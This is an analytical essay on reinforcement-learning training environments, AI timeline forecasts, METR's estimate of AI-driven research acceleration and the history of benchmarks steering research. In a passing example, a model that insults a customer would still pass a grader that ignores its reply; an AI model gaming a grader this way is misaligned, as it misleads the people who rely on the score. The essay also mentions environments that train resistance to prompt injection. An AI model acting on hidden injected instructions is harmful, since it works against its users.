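Greenblatt was answering people who thought poor environments had held RL back. They believed companies had scaled up RL compute too quickly to find enough decent tasks, and that the first big run on good ones would bring a jump in capability. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about useless environments gives this view some support. Greenblatt called it "a pretty specific hypothesis" because it would be true only if companies had so far gained little from good environments and if environments were a much better use of money than anything else. He saw little public evidence for it.

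Even a real jump in environment quality might not change a forecast much. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for how well a company uses it) equals only about half a year of progress. He was writing about botched training runs, but the same conversion works for environments. If better environments were equivalent to four times the compute, every later milestone would arrive about six months sooner, but the pace afterward would not change.

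He allowed that breakthroughs can depart from the trend, and counted perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition model AlexNet, and possibly generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1. In his view, RL and reasoning models had made progress in 2025 only somewhat faster than the trend.

### The record of 2026

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. He extrapolated that models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate within three years, which implies that METR's time horizon would double roughly every six months. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about a work week, doubling about every three months.

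This was above the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months and would have reached only about 8 hours by September 2026. But *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth had already sped up to tenfold a year, and that progress on Epoch AI's capability index had also become about twice as fast in early 2024. At tenfold a year, the horizon would have reached about 28 hours, which is close to a work week given how imprecise these measurements are.

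METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

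The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This matters because Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

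Greenblatt was probably wrong about the pace, at least at Anthropic, but the people he was answering weren't clearly right about the cause. They expected a jump from better environments, but METR mainly credits AI that helps with research. Environments may still be among the other factors of late 2025, and some of the AI assistance may have gone into building them.

GLM-5.3 looks more like the predicted jump, since it came out two months after GLM-5.2 and scored 11 points higher on one version of Artificial Analysis' index. But that gain brought Z.ai closer to the leading companies without raising the trend at the frontier.

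### Models that build environments for their successors

A model that can write software and check answers can also help build training environments. Its successor trains on more or better environments, becomes more capable, and can build still better ones. Greenblatt accepts that this feedback could make progress faster than exponential, just as automating the rest of AI research could. The feedback would keep raising the pace of progress, unlike a single improvement in environments.

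How much AI speeds up progress by helping to build training environments depends on how long the rest of development takes. If a new model takes ten months to develop, and the company must spend the first three building environments before it can start anything else, making that step three times as fast cuts the total to eight months, a 1.25-fold speed-up. Even if the step became instant, the model would still take seven months, a 1.43-fold speed-up. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to shorten the other seven months, or the new environments would have to produce a larger improvement with each new model. The experiments by He and colleagues suggest diminishing returns instead, at least when developers add environments of similar kinds.

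Greenblatt thought the feedback should grow gradually, because models would be helping people build mediocre environments long before they could build high-quality ones on their own. He saw no reason for it to start suddenly at that later point, as some people expected. He thought some of the effect was probably happening already but had seen little sign that it was speeding up progress.

In a footnote, he made a rough guess at when models might build environments mostly by themselves. Engineers need perhaps a few days to make a new kind of high-quality environment, so a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He expected models to reach that level in about three years, around 2028.

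Models may get there sooner on METR's tasks. With the usual curve and a β of 1, GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to about ten hours at 80%. If that 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it would reach 24 hours in the first half of 2027. However, METR's tasks are clearly specified, while someone who builds an environment has to decide what counts as success, so a model could reach 24 hours on METR's tasks and still be bad at deciding that.

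Companies have automated some of the work of building environments. Agents helped Z.ai build the environments for GLM-5.3 and help DeepSeek check new tasks, though Z.ai still relies on people for part of the work. Programming is probably the most automated part. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold. These figures cover programming and other work across the company, so they are only indirect evidence about building environments.

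Expert knowledge seems harder to automate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading laboratories. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Writing the tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many to hire. McIntyre warned that anyone who tries to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop". He sells this kind of expertise, but his account agrees with the experiments in which hastily generated websites made an agent worse.

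The same article describes a disagreement about whether this shortage will last. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expects AI researchers to find learning algorithms that need far less data. People can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so such algorithms must be possible, and a small number of human-made tasks might then be enough to check that a model's skills generalize. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, replies that even a more efficient learner would need data that mostly doesn't exist. For example, nobody has written down everything that experienced people know about choosing experiments or running a huge computing cluster. Reed thinks even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months, and the first attempt to use it would fail.

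Reed's objection is strongest for work that leaves few records and takes a long time to judge. It applies less to coding, where running a program can show within minutes whether it works. If the objection and the view it disputes are both partly right, environments will speed up AI research well before they produce an AI that can do most other jobs.

### Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill on generalization

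How far skills carry over from environments was also a main subject of Dwarkesh Patel's September 2026 interview with three researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). They were John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. Patel asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

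Millidge answered that models might master everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still do badly elsewhere. He thought this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalization. Schulman said that models' weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking their own work, hold back the rest. A model may write far more code than a person, but that "doesn't make you 100X more productive".

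O'Neill doubted that more environments would be enough. Pretraining ran into diminishing returns, and then RL started a new curve, so the overall trend looked smooth. If the next step needs another discovery as big as RL, he wasn't sure that models trained in current environments could make that discovery, even if the environments were designed for AI research. Greenblatt explains trends in a similar way, but O'Neill concludes that progress could stall.

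张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary and partial transcript, includes explanations of why RL has worked better than many expected a year earlier. Millidge credited much of this to the synthetic reasoning data that developers add between pretraining and RL. He estimated that this data takes a model 80% of the way to the state it reaches after RL. He also argued that the single bit of information from a grader is valuable because it concerns what matters, whereas imitation makes a model match every token, including the unimportant ones. This is a partial answer to Ord's calculation of how little information RL provides.

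Schulman said the most important advances often came from generalization that nobody had good reason to expect. Predicting the next token taught models to understand text, and training on tasks with checkable answers improved them on tasks that are harder to check. If he is right, a forecaster with a complete list of a laboratory's environments still couldn't reliably predict the resulting model's abilities.

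According to Millidge, a model trained indefinitely with RL from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers go back and train a new base. O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little. This protects the model's general abilities but limits how much new knowledge it can take in. Consistent with this, GLM-5.3's scores on hard knowledge questions hardly rose.

Their forecasts, measured from September 2026, differ most on research.

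| | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do a remote office worker's job | About 1 year, with uneven abilities | 3 years | 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 years through a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| AI outperforms top experts at all computer-based work | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

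O'Neill expects useful AI office workers almost as soon as Schulman does, but research gains much later. He thinks his own productivity is limited by how fast he can absorb results and choose the next experiment. Millidge expects some fields to lag because nobody will use compute to train models for them. The choice of environments would then matter for forecasts about particular jobs, even if it hardly affects the overall trend.

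### EdgeBench and learning during use

Models can also learn from an environment after training ends. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, measures this with 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each agent can test its work locally and submit versions to a separate judge, which returns a score or other feedback.

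The team ran five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, which comes to about 24,000 hours. Additional experiments, including runs of up to 72 hours, brought the total to roughly 38,000. Averaged over all the tasks, each agent's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

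S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. This is Khatri and colleagues' formula for RL, with compute replaced by time and the starting score set to zero.

The team explains the curve by treating a task as many small parts, where finishing one part helps with others. In the simplest case, every finished part helps equally with every unfinished one. If x is the finished share and u is the logarithm of t / t_mid, then

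dx/du = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because few parts are finished, and again at the end because few are left. Solving this equation gives the curve above. Because u is a logarithm, each doubling of time is an equal step in the equation, so going from 6 hours to 12 counts the same as going from 1 to 2.

The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation for every agent. When the team fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. Such accuracy is limited evidence for the curve, because a best score so far can never fall and many smooth curves will fit an average of such scores. The S-shape has better support than the exact formula, since three other S-shaped formulas had typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. A straight line in log time did clearly worse, at 0.72.

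Progress on single tasks looks different from the average, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some setbacks. O'Neill described the same pattern in RL training, where a model's pass rate on one task may jump from 0.5% to 90% while the average over many tasks rises steadily.

A forecaster can't use this curve to predict what more training environments would do, because the agents' parameters don't change in EdgeBench. An agent improves because it keeps its files, test results and a record of what it has tried, and agents that continued from this experience did better than agents that restarted. The same model starts the next task without any of it. RL changes the model's parameters, so the model takes what it has learned to every later task.

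The two kinds of learning may eventually merge. O'Neill said the coding company Cursor tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. But he said that after hundreds of small updates of some kinds, models begin to lose abilities learned earlier.

*EdgeBench* also reports that, among frontier models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents learn during a task has doubled about every three months. This trend could be useful for forecasting because much real work depends on private records and tools that no training environment contains, so agents must learn about them during the task. Training on long tasks may have caused part of the increase, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways.

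### What forecasters use

None of the main forecasting models takes the supply of environments as an input. At most, they include data in some broader quantity. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI investment, counts higher-quality data and better algorithms as part of software efficiency. Doubling software efficiency has the same effect in the model as doubling compute.

A forecaster can convert better environments into a fixed amount of extra compute if they only reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given score, but not if they raise the highest score that training can reach. Some changes of method did raise that limit in the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

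The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed model of how AI speeds up its own development. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), includes compute, human labor, the automation of coding and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Co-author Eli Lifland thought data might be a tighter constraint than the model assumes. Partly for that reason, he put his own median for fully automated coding at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030.

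The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable a model must be to automate coding, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would be enough. In August they added two alternatives, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers.

The November update changed the forecasts far more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's assessment that AI assistance had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working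 without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| What the method uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The gain in research speed per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
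| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent, since much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The most important input is also uncertain. If AI explains 80% of a twofold acceleration, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other laboratories, that factor falls to 1.3.

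Environments affect all of these forecasts indirectly, through past improvements in the models. If laboratories can keep increasing the supply of environments as before, leaving that supply out of the forecasts does little harm. If skilled task writers run short, the forecasts will be too early. If models learn to build good environments by themselves, the forecasts may be too late.

The risk is probably greatest for forecasts about work outside AI research. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would require models to become very good at jobs that still have few realistic environments and no reliable graders, or to generalize to those jobs from other work. In its December 2025 description of its model, the group calls the step from AI research to general abilities "very rough".

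Someone can consider environments the bottleneck without forecasting fast progress. Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay that made the bottleneck claim, debated the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is at least consistent with the essay's claim that each demanding environment takes specialists months to build.

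## How earlier measures redirected research

A measure of progress can also change what researchers work on. If laboratories and funders judged AI by its training environments, money and people would move towards work suited to those environments. AI researchers have adopted several new measures since the 1980s, each at about the same time as a change in methods. The timing alone does not prove that the measures redirected research, because a new method may also make a new measure attractive.

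### Shared test sets in speech and translation

American research on machine translation and speech recognition nearly stopped after two attacks by John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966, a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding translation. In 1969, he complained that a typical speech project was "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, Liberman judges that the second attack did even more damage.

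DARPA, the US military's research agency, kept funding other kinds of AI. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes grants of two to three million dollars a year, with few conditions, to leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT. Much of this work relied on handwritten rules, and by the late 1980s it had lost most of its support because of its failures.

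When Charles Wayne started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, he had to convince skeptics that it would avoid Pierce's criticisms. He had every team work on the same task with the same data, and software scored the results. *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) lists three ingredients of this "common task" method: public training data, competitors who try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores each rule on hidden test data.

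DARPA held the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed with a system from the company BBN that used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for working out which words most probably produced a sound. The statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily.

DARPA then used the method for translation, text retrieval, summarization and other language problems. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls being sure in 1984 that Jelinek's statistics could not be useful for language. About five years later, he was often meeting Jelinek at DARPA's events. Few papers on computational linguistics had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later.

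For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on language technology. Some missed the years when DARPA would fund wild ideas that might become breakthroughs, and blamed the emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others thought the scores had helped the field give up elegant techniques that didn't work. The 1996 *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* made the narrower criticism that two American text-processing contests encouraged task-specific shortcuts over promising technologies.

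DARPA's measure was only one reason speech researchers adopted statistical methods. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Jelinek's group at IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition, scored on fixed test sets, since the 1970s, so the method and the measure came partly from the same people. Computers had also become fast enough to train such models. But IBM's example had persuaded few others in more than a decade, while two DARPA contests persuaded many. The measure probably brought the change forward by years, especially since DARPA could reward the winners with grants.

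The European Commission rejected contests of this kind in 1995 after looking at the cost, according to *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*. Europe is still not a clean control group for the American contests, because European researchers could read the results and copy the winning methods.

The same tests may later have delayed a better method. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but that statistical systems led the benchmarks until about 2014. The benchmarks correctly showed that neural networks translated worse on the computers of the 1990s. The loss, if there was one, was that few people worked on improving neural translation in the meantime.

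### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labeled images. From 2010 to 2017, its creators held an annual contest in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed for each picture. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points below the runner-up's. It was the only neural network in the contest that year. By 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019).

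Koch and Peterson estimated how many AI papers used each method from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013 onward. The number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank.

AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. It differed mainly in size, with 60 million parameters compared to LeNet's 10,000 or so. Training a network that large required graphics chips and a very large set of labeled pictures, and researchers had only recently gained access to both.

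Dotan and Milli give a good reason to doubt that the chips and data caused the change and that ImageNet merely recorded it. Neural networks from one Swiss laboratory had won four other computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, with much less effect on the field. The method's success at ImageNet must therefore have meant more to other researchers than those earlier wins.

The size of the test is part of the explanation. The better established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 74 times as many images (1,461,406). A method that keeps improving with more data has a much greater advantage on the larger set. When ImageNet's creators introduced it in 2009, skeptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories before managing one well.

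In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. But neural networks had also done well in speech recognition shortly before that result, so researchers would probably have adopted them eventually.

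Dotan and Milli's main argument is that the ImageNet contest ranked programs by accuracy and did not penalize methods that needed a great deal of data and computation. Machine learning papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and favor methods that need few. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. After 2012, the compute used for the leading models doubled about every three and a half months, compared with every two years before.

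This suggests that measure and method strengthened each other. A related preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and those networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had little else to judge them by. Such scores also made it natural to treat size as progress, since a laboratory could raise its ranking by building a larger model. Laboratories later followed formulas in much the same way, building larger models after Kaplan's scaling laws and training on more text after Chinchilla.

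### How many researchers use the same tests

Researchers also came to use ImageNet as a test for problems it was not designed for. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how tens of thousands of machine learning papers used datasets. Only 7.5% of the papers on generating images tested their models on datasets made for that purpose.

One study measured whether researchers were converging on fewer datasets using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if the papers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If a field has four datasets and uses one of them seven times and the others once each, the coefficient is 0.6, after a correction for small samples. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.6. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient had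 risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

Twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all dataset uses. A few companies and universities therefore had a large influence on which problems other researchers worked on, whether or not they intended it. But the figures can't show what those researchers would have studied otherwise. Some concentration is useful, because results on different tests are hard to compare.

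### Atari, Gym and Universe

Researchers were already using environments to measure AI progress about a decade before the current interest in them. In 2012, Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which let programs play Atari 2600 games. A program received the screen image and the game's score, and controlled the joystick. Because dozens of games shared one interface, researchers could test whether a single learning method worked on all of them.

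DeepMind trained neural networks to play seven Atari games in 2013 and 49 in 2015. In the later study, the networks reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, starting from random parameters and using about 38 days' worth of play.

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016, giving Atari games, simulated robots and other environments a common interface. Universe followed in December, with more than 1,000 environments that included browser games and websites. Agents in Universe saw the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, much as agents do today when they train in copies of office software. But OpenAI soon dropped Universe in favor of a library of console games.

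Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, said in a 2025 interview that it had come far too early. An agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row and each step offers ten choices, a random agent succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. A model that has read about websites and chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts, which is close to the best range for reinforcement learning.

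Some Atari games had the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring anything, and DeepMind's 2015 network scored zero.

Pretraining is the main difference between today's models and the earlier Atari networks. Today's models start with enough knowledge to succeed occasionally, and they can read the instructions for a new task. One model also trains on thousands of tasks, whereas each Atari network learned only one game. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, the game programmer John Carmack writes that after a decade of work, a system that keeps learning several tasks efficiently is still far off.

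DeepMind's network made the Arcade Learning Environment popular as a measure. The environment came first, but it attracted wide attention only after the network did well on it. Gym and Universe were released after that.

Researchers began moving from games to text while games still posed unsolved problems. The first influential pretrained language models appeared in 2018, but DeepMind did not beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games until March 2020. By then, many researchers were moving to text because language models could do more kinds of work. GPT-3, for example, could translate text and answer questions, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

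### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE combined nine language tests, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, into one average score. Models improved so quickly that a harder version, SuperGLUE, was ready before they passed the human score on GLUE.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Number of tests | 9 | 8 |
| Human score | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| First model above the human score | June 2019 | January 2021 |
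| Time taken | 14 months | 20 months |

The human scores came from people with brief training rather than experts, so exceeding them did not mean that models understood language as well as people do. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that ImageNet and GLUE can't measure general ability in vision or language, because any dataset contains particular tasks that somebody chose. One of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that researchers had spent about 20 years getting better at labeling parts of speech. Newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months.

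GLUE is the weakest example of a measure redirecting research. ELMo, a pretrained model that improved results on several language tasks, came out two months before GLUE. GLUE's average score suited pretraining because it rewarded models that could adapt to many tasks. In October 2018, Google's BERT, which learned from a large body of text before training on each test, raised the best score by 7.7 points to 80.5. But most researchers would surely have noticed BERT anyway, since it also did well on other tests. GLUE was also short-lived, so it had little time to influence research, while DARPA's contests shaped work on speech for decades.

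Harder tests replaced the earlier ones, starting in 2020 with MMLU, a set of exam questions that models had to answer without first training on thousands of examples. Tasks for agents, such as repairing software, came next. Language researchers were already unusually quick to make new tests. Koch and colleagues found that in a typical language field, 76% of the datasets in use were made for the task at hand, compared with 53% in computer vision. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language model benchmarks which found that saturation had become the norm. They object that the field keeps replacing saturated tests without asking whether it should rely on tests so heavily.

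### Work that software can't grade

Today's interest in environments, like the earlier interest in Atari, began with a method. Reinforcement learning worked on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and laboratories then wanted more tasks with graders. Barber and Denain found in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* that mathematics and coding came first, followed by office work.

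That order suggests that ease of grading affects which work laboratories choose. They also have other reasons to work on coding, since customers pay for it and it speeds up their own research. Competition mathematics is therefore better evidence, because its answers are easy to check but few customers need it.

Lotfi and colleagues worry most about research on AI safety. Judging whether a model is safe or shares people's aims requires standards that people first have to agree on, unlike judging whether a program recognizes a cat, where the answer doesn't depend on who is judging. They warn that although higher scores often meant real progress in image recognition, laboratories can't assume the same for questions like safety. They argue from history and don't measure how much safety research the field has lost.

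Other work is hard to grade because its results arrive late. A company may need a year to find out whether a hiring plan was good. Teaching and negotiation depend on how another person responds, and a simulated person may respond in ways that no real one would.

METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. This is some evidence that they are behind on work that has no automatic grader, though such work may simply be harder to learn. An automatic grader doesn't guarantee progress. GLM-5.3 hardly improved on difficult exam and physics questions, even though software can check the answers.

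Leaving a task out of the measure has a more direct effect now than it did in the 1980s. Researchers then paid less attention to a problem without a shared test set, but they could still work on it. In reinforcement learning, they can't train a model on a task without a grader. Even a grader may cover only part of a task. Zapier's grader, for example, ignores the model's reply, so a model that updates the right record but insults the customer would pass.

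Environment builders are trying to extend training to more kinds of work. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk from the environment company Prime Intellect, Brown (2026) covers using language models as judges, drawing scoring criteria from web searches, and using real code changes as examples. These methods allow training on tasks that have no exact answer, but they also bring back grading errors, which are likely to be worse for a hiring plan than for mathematics.
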